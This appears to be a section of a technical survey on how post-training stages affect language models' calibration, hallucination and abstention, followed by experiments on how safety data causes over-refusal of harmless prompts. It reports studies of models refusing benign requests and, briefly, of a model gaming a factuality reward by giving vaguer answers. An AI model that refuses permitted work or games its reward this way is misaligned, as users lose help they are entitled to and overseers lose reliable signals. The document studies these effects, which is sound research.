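Recall Rewrite cost only $44 in fees for this small dataset, but it used about 50,000 tokens per example, which would be expensive for a dataset of millions. A cheaper method, *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026), leaves the training answers as they are. A separate process marks risky factual statements in the data, and an added loss term penalizes the model for becoming too confident in the words of those statements. The method improved average scores on factual tests, but a strong penalty began to lower general ability.

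None of these experiments covers a full post-training recipe, and later stages can change how often a model abstains. Becker and colleagues also ran the biography test on the released checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. The model abstained on 9 of the 500 requests after SFT, 200 after DPO and 229 after RLVR, and the share of its claims that were supported rose from 31% to 46% and then to 52%. On WildHalu, where the model abstained much less, that share stayed between 77% and 79% at all three stages. In Tülu 3, confident errors increased at both later stages, but the questions left little room to abstain.

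## Experiments on preference and correctness rewards

Unknown facts in SFT data don't readily explain the confident errors that Tülu 3 gained later, during DPO and RLVR. Those stages train on judgements of answers, and these judgements may favour confident answers. Researchers have tested this by changing the reward, the preference loss or the training problems while keeping most of the training the same.

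### Reward models that favour confidence

Post-training affects the confidence a model states as well as its token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked six models to rate their confidence in proposed answers as a percentage. With plain-text prompts, the average calibration error was 0.39 for the base models and 0.55 for the instruction-tuned versions.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for a cause of overconfidence in the reward model. They took chosen and rejected answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a confidence score to each, such as "Confidence: 9". Reward models then compared two copies of the same answer, one with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. They consistently preferred the copy with the high confidence score, even for rejected answers, where a low score would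 be more appropriate. When the researchers put high scores on the rejected answers and low scores on the chosen ones, the reward models picked the rejected answer far more often than they had without any scores.

Reward model training data rarely include stated confidence scores, so this preference probably comes from something more general, such as a preference for assertive answers. Leng and colleagues didn't investigate the cause further.

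They did test whether it affects training. Starting from an SFT version of Llama 3 8B, they ran several versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The table shows their results averaged over six tests, which the model answered without a chain of thought. The last column is the chance that a right answer gets a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 means the confidence is uninformative.

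| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 54% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 54% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Same prompts, corrected reward model | 54% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Same prompts, confidence scored separately | 54% | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The third and fourth rows give the best evidence, because those runs used the same prompts and differed only in the reward model. Leng and colleagues corrected the reward model by training it further to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. This lowered the calibration error on all six tests.

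The model in the third row had apparently learned to claim almost complete certainty whatever the question. Its accuracy and calibration error add up to 99.7%. If a model is overconfident at every level, that sum is its average confidence, because its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy.

The method in the last row removes the stated confidence before the reward model scores the answer. It then adjusts the reward according to

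$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(c - 0.5)$$

where $\hat r$ is the score without the confidence line, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores and $c$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. For an answer that scores 1 point above average, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward. For an answer 1 point below average, the same confidence subtracts 0.8. The method never checks whether an answer is true, so it works only as well as the reward model can recognise good answers.

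Leng and colleagues also conclude that ordinary PPO harms calibration, but their results for Llama 3 8B don't support this. Across the six tests, with and without a chain of thought, the calibration error was lower than the SFT model's in 9 of 12 comparisons. Adding accuracy and error, as before, suggests that stated confidence rose slightly in all 12, but accuracy usually rose more. When Mistral 7B answered directly, the error rose on five of the six tests, by less than 2 points each time. A biased reward model can therefore make a model claim more confidence than it should, but the damage was large only when training included prompts that asked for a confidence score. Even in the corrected versions, the confidence scores barely ranked right answers above wrong ones.

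### Preference collapse

The high confidence shown in a model's token probabilities may have a different cause. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute it to preference collapse, in which a model favours the preferred answer more strongly than people do. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a model that matched their preferences would give A 70% of the probability it assigns to the two answers, while a collapsed model might give it 99%. They propose that this collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct.

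The DPO loss makes such a collapse plausible. If the training data included all the votes on a pair, 70% for A and 30% for B, the loss would be lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 0.7$, where $\Delta = s(y_c) - s(y_r)$ is the gap between the shifts of the chosen and rejected answers. This gives $\beta\Delta = \ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. But preference datasets usually record only one verdict per pair. The loss on that verdict keeps falling as the gap grows, so it favors an ever-larger gap whether the preference was mild or unanimous.

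Xiao and colleagues tested four poorly calibrated models, including a DPO version of Tülu 3 8B. They fine-tuned each on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with correct answers and measured calibration on 2,000 others from the same sources. Calibration error across the four models fell from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07. For Tülu 3, it fell from 0.195 to 0.024, and accuracy rose from 62% to 64%. On science questions from a separate test, Tülu 3's calibration error fell from 0.121 to 0.069.

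This shows that the damage is reversible, but it is weak evidence that preference collapse caused it, because training on correct answers to similar questions might repair overconfidence from any source. A better test, which the researchers did not run, would vary how lopsided the preferences are and measure calibration afterwards.

The same study also tested a simpler repair, temperature scaling, which divides all the model's logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities) by a single number. This makes every prediction less extreme without changing the order of the options. It removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error in the four models, so around half of the problem looks like a general sharpening of probabilities.

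Not every post-trained model has this problem. Xiao and colleagues chose these four models because their calibration was notably poor, and they report that Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was reasonably well calibrated in their tests.

### Whether DPO ever stops widening the gap

Huang and colleagues argue that the DPO objective itself drives confidence upwards without limit. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is

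$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

This is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so training can always lower the loss by widening the gap. They reason that when the model has no knowledge that separates two answers, it can widen the gap only by inflating its logits, until the probability of the first token approaches 1.

The formula is right, but the slope shrinks quickly. The table gives its size at the common setting $\beta = 0.1$.

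| Gap $\Delta$ | Size of the slope | Share of the starting slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.027 | 54% |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.01% |

A gap that would grow to infinity with endless training may barely grow once it reaches a few dozen units. The SFT loss also keeps falling until the target token has a probability of exactly 1, so a slope that never reaches zero can't by itself explain why DPO would do more harm than SFT.

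A large gap between whole answers is also weak evidence of a large change at any single token. The gap $\Delta$ sums changes over every token in both answers. If each answer has 200 tokens, a gap of 50 requires only that the model multiply the probability of each chosen token by about 1.13 and divide the probability of each rejected token by the same amount. The loss does not require a large change at the first token or at the token that carries a fact. In a short answer, such as a name, the same gap requires a larger change per token, but preference data consist mostly of longer replies.

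Some of the study's results count against a simple link between the gap and confident errors. The researchers trained Mistral 7B Instruct for one epoch on 3,000 pairs from each of two preference datasets. The largest margin on the training pairs was 36.7 with UltraFeedback and only 9.0 with Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Yet the model's confident errors rose from 1,615 before training to 1,718 with HH-RLHF and only 1,630 with UltraFeedback. The content of the preferences apparently mattered more than the size of the margin.

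### Repeated training with a capped gap

To test the argument directly, Huang and colleagues changed the loss so that it stops rewarding a wider gap beyond a certain point. They replace $\beta\Delta$ with the smaller of $\beta\Delta$ and a cap,

$$M_{\max} = M_0 \exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H_{\text{ref}}}{\ln |V|}\right)$$

where $H_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's entropy at the first token of its answer and $|V|$ is the size of its vocabulary. The constants $M_0$ and $\gamma$ set the height of the cap and how quickly it falls as entropy rises. With their main setting of $M_0 = 3.8$, a reference model that is certain of its first token has a cap of 3.8, and one that is unsure has a lower cap. Once a pair reaches the cap, it no longer affects the weights. At $\beta = 0.1$, a cap of 3.8 corresponds to a gap of 38, where the slope has already fallen to about 4% of its starting value.

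They trained Mistral 7B Instruct for up to ten epochs on the same 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tested it on the 22,267 factual questions from their checkpoint comparison.

| Epochs | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, capped | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, capped | Calibration error, DPO | Calibration error, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 0.282 | 0.279 |
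| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% | 0.391 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 0.410 | 0.363 |

Between the first and eighth epochs of ordinary DPO, confident errors rose by 48% and accuracy fell by almost 4 points. With the cap, neither got worse. The two runs differed only in the loss, so continuing to widen the gap appears to cause harm when a model sees the same pairs many times.

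The harm after one epoch is much smaller. A full pass through the data added 15 confident errors to the 1,615 the model started with, an increase of about 1%. Stopping there would have avoided most of the later damage without a new loss function. These runs therefore don't explain how the DPO stage of Tülu 3 more than doubled the number of confident errors. That stage used a different starting model and hundreds of thousands of pairs, and either difference could matter.

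The cap also didn't stop overconfidence in general. The capped model's accuracy stayed at 47.6%, but its calibration error rose from 0.279 to 0.363, so its average confidence must have kept growing. There were fewer errors above the 0.95 threshold, while confidence below it presumably rose. The study's intermediate figures are uncertain because two of its tables give different counts of confident errors after 2, 3 and 5 epochs, although they agree for the epochs shown above.

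After one epoch, changing $\beta$, an ordinary DPO setting, had an effect comparable to that of the cap. DPO left 1,701 confident errors with $\beta = 0.05$, which ties the model less tightly to its starting point, and 1,595 with $\beta = 0.2$, slightly fewer than the model had at the start. SimPO, a related method without a reference model, left 1,687 and lowered accuracy to 45.4%.

The results for other models were mixed. On an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B, a second epoch raised confident errors from 102 to 132 with ordinary DPO and from 91 to 94 with the capped version. Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth, and the capped version made about 3% more confident errors than ordinary DPO. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's high initial entropy, but their theorem predicts the strongest growth in that case, when the reference model spreads its probability over many answers. The argument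 may describe a real effect without predicting which models will show it.

### Correctness rewards and unanswerable problems

RLVR uses an automatic check that doesn't reward confident wording, but it may still discourage abstention because abstaining usually earns no reward. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, using mathematics problems with no solution.

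The researchers started with about 40,000 competition problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini alter some of them, for example by deleting a key fact or making a condition ambiguous. In one original problem, a number is erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, the average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the solver has to find the erased number. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has many solutions. On this version, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37 after ordinary reinforcement learning. After training that included unanswerable problems, the same model identified the missing information and answered "I don't know".

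Two of the researchers checked 300 altered problems from o3-mini and GPT-4o and judged 87% of o3-mini's to be unanswerable. The training data are therefore fairly noisy, but people verified all 246 altered problems in the test set.

The researchers used PPO to train two base models and two instruction-tuned models. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer to a solvable problem or "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after training on solvable problems alone and after training on a mix with 10% unanswerable problems. The paper calls these abstentions "refusals".

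| Model | School-level maths | Altered competition maths | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% |

Ordinary training reduced abstention in all four models, in some cases by more than 80%. The factual questions, such as "where are all aliens located?", were unrelated to the training problems. A habit of answering learned on mathematics therefore carried over to other subjects, which helps answer a question the grading argument left open.

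The comparison also shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to remove abstention. Both versions used the same algorithm and starting models, and 90% of the problems were the same. The outcome depended on whether the model was ever rewarded for abstaining. Kang and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment similarly found that the outcome depended on the reward for "I don't know".

The smallest model barely recovered, perhaps because it wrote "I don't know" too rarely to learn from the reward. Introducing the phrase through SFT first, as Goldberg suggested, could test this.

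Adding unanswerable problems lowered accuracy. The models lost at most 5 points on four tests of solvable mathematics, and between 3 and 10 on AMC 23, a set of 40 competition problems. Some loss is expected given the reward. If a model can't tell which problems are unanswerable, and 10% of them are, abstaining earns 0.1 on average. Answering earns $0.9\,p$, where $p$ is the chance of being right on a solvable problem. Abstaining is therefore better when $p$ is below about 11%, even though many of those problems have answers.

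The high scores on factual questions call for more caution because all five tests with answerable questions covered mathematics. A model that had learned to abstain on every factual question would score 100% on the unanswerable ones, and the mathematics tests would not reveal that it also abstained on answerable ones.

### Calibration under RLVR

Abstention is all-or-nothing, and a model that always answers could still signal doubt through its confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence while training it on the same collection of competition problems with a reward for correctness only. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model expressed nearly the same confidence on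 every problem.

Calibration error alone can mislead here because it falls if accuracy rises and confidence stays the same. Ma and colleagues therefore also measured overconfidence by including only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The increase is modest because the model was already badly overconfident before training.

They offer a proof that overconfidence follows from the objective, based on the claim that any policy with the highest expected reward must put all its probability on a single correct response. This claim is too strong, because a model that splits its probability evenly between two correct solutions also earns the full reward. Maximizing the reward only requires the model to put no probability on wrong answers to its training problems. Overconfidence appears if the model becomes just as decisive on new problems that it gets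 wrong.

The paper also argues that improving calibration can reduce accuracy. Among a model's sampled responses, the correct ones tend to be more confident, so training that makes them more likely also raises average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, better calibration requires lower confidence, so the two goals require opposite changes to the weights. In Ma and colleagues' tests, two earlier methods that combined both goals in one reward improved calibration but left the model less accurate than ordinary RLVR did.

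Their own method has the model state its confidence after its answer and rewards the two parts separately. The correctness reward trains only the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward trains only the confidence statement. The method judges the confidence against both the result of the single attempt and the share of right answers in a group of attempts, which is less noisy. On five mathematics tests, the calibration error of Qwen3-8B fell from 0.435 to 0.128, while its accuracy matched that of ordinary RLVR.

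### Rewards for stated confidence

One of the combined rewards, RLCR, is simple enough to analyse by hand. The model gives an answer and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.9, it earns 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, for an average of −0.27. If it states 0.3, the average is 0.09. No other confidence does better, so the best policy is to state the true probability. An honest guess with probability $p$ earns $p^2$ on average, which is never below zero. The reward therefore encourages a model to label its guesses accurately, without giving it a reason to withhold them.

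The incentive works poorly in practice if a model never outputs low confidence scores. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled responses with stated confidence from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and a 7B version of Olmo 3. All three models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and usually gave high confidence even when wrong. Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR reduced its calibration error, but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The trained model's success rate was 39% lower on a harder test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 10% lower.

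They explain this through the size of the training signal. If a model states confidence $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the signal that would make $c_i$ more likely is proportional to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the average reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the average reward over all the values the model states. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 in 99% of its attempts and 0.3 in the other 1%. The low number earns much more, but the signal in its favour is about 0.004. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the signal would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong.

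As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose a short SFT stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and assign each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 30% of the time, its right responses get a target of 0.65 and its wrong ones 0.15, so the average across all responses is still 0.3. The training data contain equal numbers of responses at each target value, so the model practices stating low confidence. It learns the reasoning only from right responses but the confidence statement from all of them.

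Adding this stage improved calibration under all five reinforcement learning methods tested, including the one by Ma and colleagues, and made stated confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy stayed about the same. How well reinforcement learning teaches calibration therefore depends on how the model already states its confidence when reinforcement learning begins, which developers can change through SFT.

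### Whether reasoning models hallucinate more

Reasoning models go through the most reinforcement learning, so if correctness rewards encourage false answers, the effect should appear in these models. Song and colleagues note that OpenAI's own evaluations found more hallucination in its reasoning models than in comparable non-reasoning ones. Independent studies disagree about the role of training, and the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the conflict between two of them. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that models trained with SFT and then RLVR generally hallucinate less, while models trained with only one of the two can make more factual errors. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that hallucination rises after large-scale reinforcement learning, even in models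 that had SFT first.

The two studies may disagree partly because they used different tests. The study that favours the full sequence used factual questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA, while the other used TruthfulQA, HaluEval and HalluQA. As the Tülu 3 scores showed, a model can get better at rejecting TruthfulQA's misconceptions without recalling obscure facts any better. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that both studies found more hallucination in reasoning models, but it leaves out the distinction between full and partial training, on which they disagree.

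Only two of the six model pairs compared in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* bear on the dispute: DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B. In the other four, the reasoning model is a smaller one fine-tuned on R1's written reasoning. That is SFT without reinforcement learning, and the rival paper also found that such models can make more errors. R1 itself went through two rounds each of SFT and reinforcement learning, so comparing it with V3 can't isolate the effect of either.

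The paper traces most errors to wrong reasoning steps and suggests that the reward causes them because it checks only the final answer. This is plausible, but comparing finished models can't confirm it. Results from single training sequences are also inconclusive, since RLVR after SFT and DPO made biographies more accurate in Olmo 3 7B but added confident errors in Tülu 3.

Recent benchmarks suggest that if reasoning models generally hallucinate more than other models, the cause is more likely to be their training than the length of their reasoning. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models handle things that don't exist, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in non-reasoning ones, but the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at a medium reasoning level than at a low one. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested models on a controlled simulated world and found that GPT-5.5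 had a hallucination rate of 4.8% with reasoning switched off and between 4.8% and 5.0% at every other setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 7.2% without reasoning and between 7.7% and 8.1% with it. Claude's rate rose substantially only on questions about cause and effect, from 19.7% to 27.1% at the highest setting.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce hallucination if the reward directly measures factual accuracy. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), from researchers at Meta and the University of Washington, first rewarded a model for the share of its claims that an automatic checker could support. The model learned to raise its score by giving less detailed or less relevant answers. The researchers then rewarded detail and relevance as well. Across six tests of long answers, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and the answers became 23% more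 detailed.

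## Experiments on safety data and over-refusal

A model that learns to abstain can do so too often, as the Recall Rewrite model did when it declined requests for creative writing. Safety training carries a similar risk because it pairs harmful requests with refusals without marking which part of a request makes it harmful. Experiments that vary these examples show how models come to refuse harmless requests and what limits this over-refusal.

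### The amount of safety data

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on each mixture. Most of the safety examples paired a harmful instruction with a refusal from GPT-3.5. Without any safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples, or about 2–5% of the data, made its responses substantially less harmful and left its scores on general tests about the same.

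With 2,000 safety examples, or 9% of the data, the model gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?". The sample is small, but Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* when they repeated the recipe on three newer models with 1,000 safety examples. Those models refused 21–34% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts.

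Refusals learned from questions did not fully carry over to instructions. Bianchi and colleagues found that a model trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than a model trained to refuse such instructions. Yet a word shared with harmful prompts, such as "shoot", could cause a model to refuse a safe one.

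Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models and measured the trade-off on a much larger test set of 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts. When the training data contained only refusals, three of the five models refused at least 96% of harmless prompts after ten training steps (320 examples). Mixing in helpful answers prevented this. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

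| Model | Before training | 5% refusals in the data | 20% refusals in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19 / 86 | 18 / 92 | 26 / 95 |
| Fanar 9B | 29 / 75 | 9 / 79 | 13 / 87 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11 / 80 | 26 / 93 | 35 / 96 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10 / 71 | 23 / 92 | 32 / 96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 / 70 | 19 / 92 | 28 / 96 |

Both rates rose in every model as the share of refusals went from 5% to 20%. But Fanar, the most overcautious model at the start, refused far fewer harmless prompts after training than before, so SFT with some safety data doesn't always increase over-refusal. Small differences in the table mean little, because the runs didn't all get the same amount of training and the automatic judge matched human labels on only 89% of 300 audited responses.

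How much false refusals matter depends on how rare harmful requests are. Let $p$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $h$ the share of those that the model refuses, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

$$\text{mistaken share of refusals} = \frac{(1-p)\,f}{(1-p)\,f + p\,h}$$

Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and a model refuses 95% of these and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it refuses 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. So 495 of its 590 refusals, about 84%, are mistaken. Even if it refused only 1% of harmless requests, about 51% of its refusals would be mistaken.

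If the Arabic results applied to the same 10,000 requests, raising the share of refusals in Qwen2.5 7B's data from 5% to 20% would block about 4 more harmful requests and 890 more harmless ones. The real increase in blocked harmless requests would probably be smaller, because ordinary users ask fewer sensitive questions than the benchmark contains.

Recent models still differ widely in how often they refuse harmless prompts. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turned harmful prompts into templates and filled the blanks with harmless words, in 60 languages. Gemma 4 31B refused 3% of the resulting prompts and GPT-OSS-20B refused 32%. Human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so these figures may overstate over-refusal. Qwen3.5 27B refused 3.5% of the harmless prompts and complied with no more than 0.5% of the harmful ones,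 but its false refusal rate rose to 17% on a second set of templates.

### Harmless wording as a cue for refusal

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that the harmless parts of a harmful request become cues for refusal, which they call refusal triggers. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the harmless phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video". Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model learns to associate these phrases with refusal too.

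To extract the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training prompt and rewrite the prompt to keep those events but remove the harmful intent. They accepted a rewrite only if GPT-4o would answer it. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about accessing a filing cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely".

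GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger at three levels of similarity to the original. Level 1 rewrites kept the content but changed the wording, level 2 rewrites could drop one detail, and level 3 rewrites could drop any number of details. The table shows how often two models refused these harmless prompts before and after safety training. The Llama 3 model was an "uncensored" version that rarely refused anything before the training.

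| Prompt | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 4% | 71% | 22% | 67% |
| Level 1 | 3% | 71% | 17% | 66% |
| Level 2 | 3% | 64% | 15% | 62% |
| Level 3 | 2% | 45% | 3% | 32% |

Refusals became less common the further prompts were from the training data. But Level 3 prompts are also vaguer and less alarming, and Llama 2 refused fewer of them even before this training. Llama 3 gives better evidence because it refused almost no prompts at any distance before the training. Xue and colleagues compared the model's internal activations and found that the harmless prompts it refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered.

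Their remedy is to add the triggers to the training data, paired with helpful answers. They compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, using the same harmful data in both cases. The table gives the results of SFT on Llama 3. The last column is the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse.

| Training data | General chat refused | School maths refused | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmful requests not refused |
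|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% | 17% | 86% |
| Refusals and Alpaca | 57% | 96% | 99.9% | 1% |
| Refusals and triggers | 21% | 1% | 59% | 8% |
| Refusals and level 3 rewrites | 60% | not reported | not reported | 4% |

Replacing the triggers with their level 3 rewrites removed the whole benefit on general chat. The helpful examples therefore seem to work because they resemble the harmful ones, which supports the trigger explanation.

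The size of the improvement is less certain. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the level before training, but their own figures show that Llama 3's refusal rate rose on all five harmless tests. The Alpaca baseline is also strangely poor. It refused 96% of school maths problems after training on thousands of helpful answers, while Bianchi and colleagues' models still answered general instructions after training on a similar mixture. The method's improvement over a better-tuned baseline would be smaller.

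### Stock sentences in the training answers

The wording of the refusals matters as well as the wording of the requests. A typical refusal in safety data starts with a stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and then gives a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples, keeping the prompts fixed and changing only the form of the refusals. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

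| Form of the refusals | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful AdvBench prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reason | 39% | 2% |
| Reason, then stock sentence | 60% | 2% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 3% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% |
| Reason that names the request | 80% | 4% |

The model trained on stock sentences with reasons refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the one trained on reasons alone gave the steps. Dropping the stock sentence reduced safety only slightly. Compliance with a second set of harmful prompts rose from 2% to 6%, but the average success rate on four jailbreak-style tests was about the same (21% with the stock sentence, 20% without).

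The harmful prompts never changed, so their wording can't be the only cause of over-refusal. If every refusal opens with the same words, a model can lower its loss by learning one response to anything that looks alarming. A reason such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal" depends on the content of the request, so the model must use that content to learn to produce it.

### How one update affects other prompts

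Lu and colleagues explain the spread of refusals through learning dynamics, the study of how a training step on one prompt changes a model's response to another. They consider only the first token of the response, since it largely decides whether the model refuses. If the model trains on prompt $x$ with response $y$, then for another prompt $x'$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \;\approx\; -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y)$$

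The term $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw scores for $x$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $K$ measures how strongly a weight update for $x$ also changes the raw scores for $x'$, and $A$ converts those changes into changes in log-probability. Kaplan and colleagues used similar reasoning to explain how learning new facts disturbs a model's knowledge of old ones.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a model either refuses or complies, and training raises its log-odds of refusing a harmful prompt from −3 to +3. The probability of refusal then rises from 5% to 95%. If a harmless prompt with similar wording receives 80% of that change in log-odds, its refusal probability rises from 5% to 86%. An ordinary prompt that receives 10% of the change goes from 5% to 8%.

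Lu and colleagues estimated $K$ using 25 prompts of each kind. The similarity between harmful prompts and harmless ones that merely sound alarming was high when SFT began and stayed fairly stable throughout, so they attribute it to pretraining. On this account, SFT teaches the model to refuse, and similarities that the model already had determine which other prompts the refusals spread to.

Refusal probability also rose on ordinary prompts while Qwen2.5 1.5B trained on the mixture of general and safety data. For "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms", it reached about 10% in the early and middle phases. This figure is the sum of the probabilities of a fixed list of phrases, and it counts some responses twice because the list includes both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with". At this level, the model would still normally answer if it always picked its most probable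 token. The sum also rose sharply over a set of 300 ordinary prompts, which is better evidence of a general effect than the 10% figure from one prompt.

If similarity causes refusals to spread, lowering it before SFT should reduce over-refusal. Before repeating the same SFT, the researchers added a contrastive stage that pushes apart the model's internal representations of 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless but alarming ones. Qwen2.5 7B then answered 71% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, compared with 34% without the extra stage, and its safety score fell by only one point. Adding the same 250 harmless prompts to the SFT data instead raised the figure only to 53%.

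In Llama 3 8B, the contrastive stage raised it from 59% to 85%, while the extra SFT data made no difference. The stage also lowered the model's scores on general knowledge tests by up to 6 points. SFT was the same with and without this stage, so how far refusals spread depends on the model's state before SFT as well as on the safety data.

### Tracing refusals to single examples

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) tried to estimate how individual SFT examples affect refusal. They described each test prompt by 75 features of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct's internal activations, with labels such as "violent scene requests", and fitted a linear formula that predicts refusal from these features. They then simulated one training step on a single example and calculated how the formula's weights would change.

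The formula was correct on 64–70% of held-out prompts. On two of the three test sets, it scored 67% and 70%, compared with 63% and 68% for always predicting the more common outcome, so estimates based on it are rough.

According to these estimates, one example, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog, strengthened the link between refusal and violent scenes, but also the links between refusal and religious groups, ethnic groups and trivia questions.

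The researchers then trained the model on 200 examples, half of which were refusals that all began with "I can't provide this." The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| Training examples | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 | 97 | 38 |
| Automatically flagged examples removed | 96 | 36 |
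| Examples flagged and then confirmed by a person removed | 96 | 28 |

Human review of the flagged examples apparently prevented ten false refusals and one correct refusal. But the researchers did not test removing the same number of examples at random, so the improvement may simply come from having fewer refusals in the data.

### SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO compared

Lambert thinks developers' data guidelines cause over-refusal more than the training method does. Xue and colleagues came close to testing this by training the same Llama 3 model on the same harmful and Alpaca data, with SFT and separately with reinforcement learning that used a rule-based reward for safe responses. The SFT model refused 57% of general chat prompts and 96% of school maths problems, while the reinforcement learning model refused 7% and 0%.

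With either method, however, the model refused more than 98% of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts. The choice of method affected how often the model refused ordinary requests, but made little difference for requests that closely resemble harmful ones. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning penalized moving away from the starting model.

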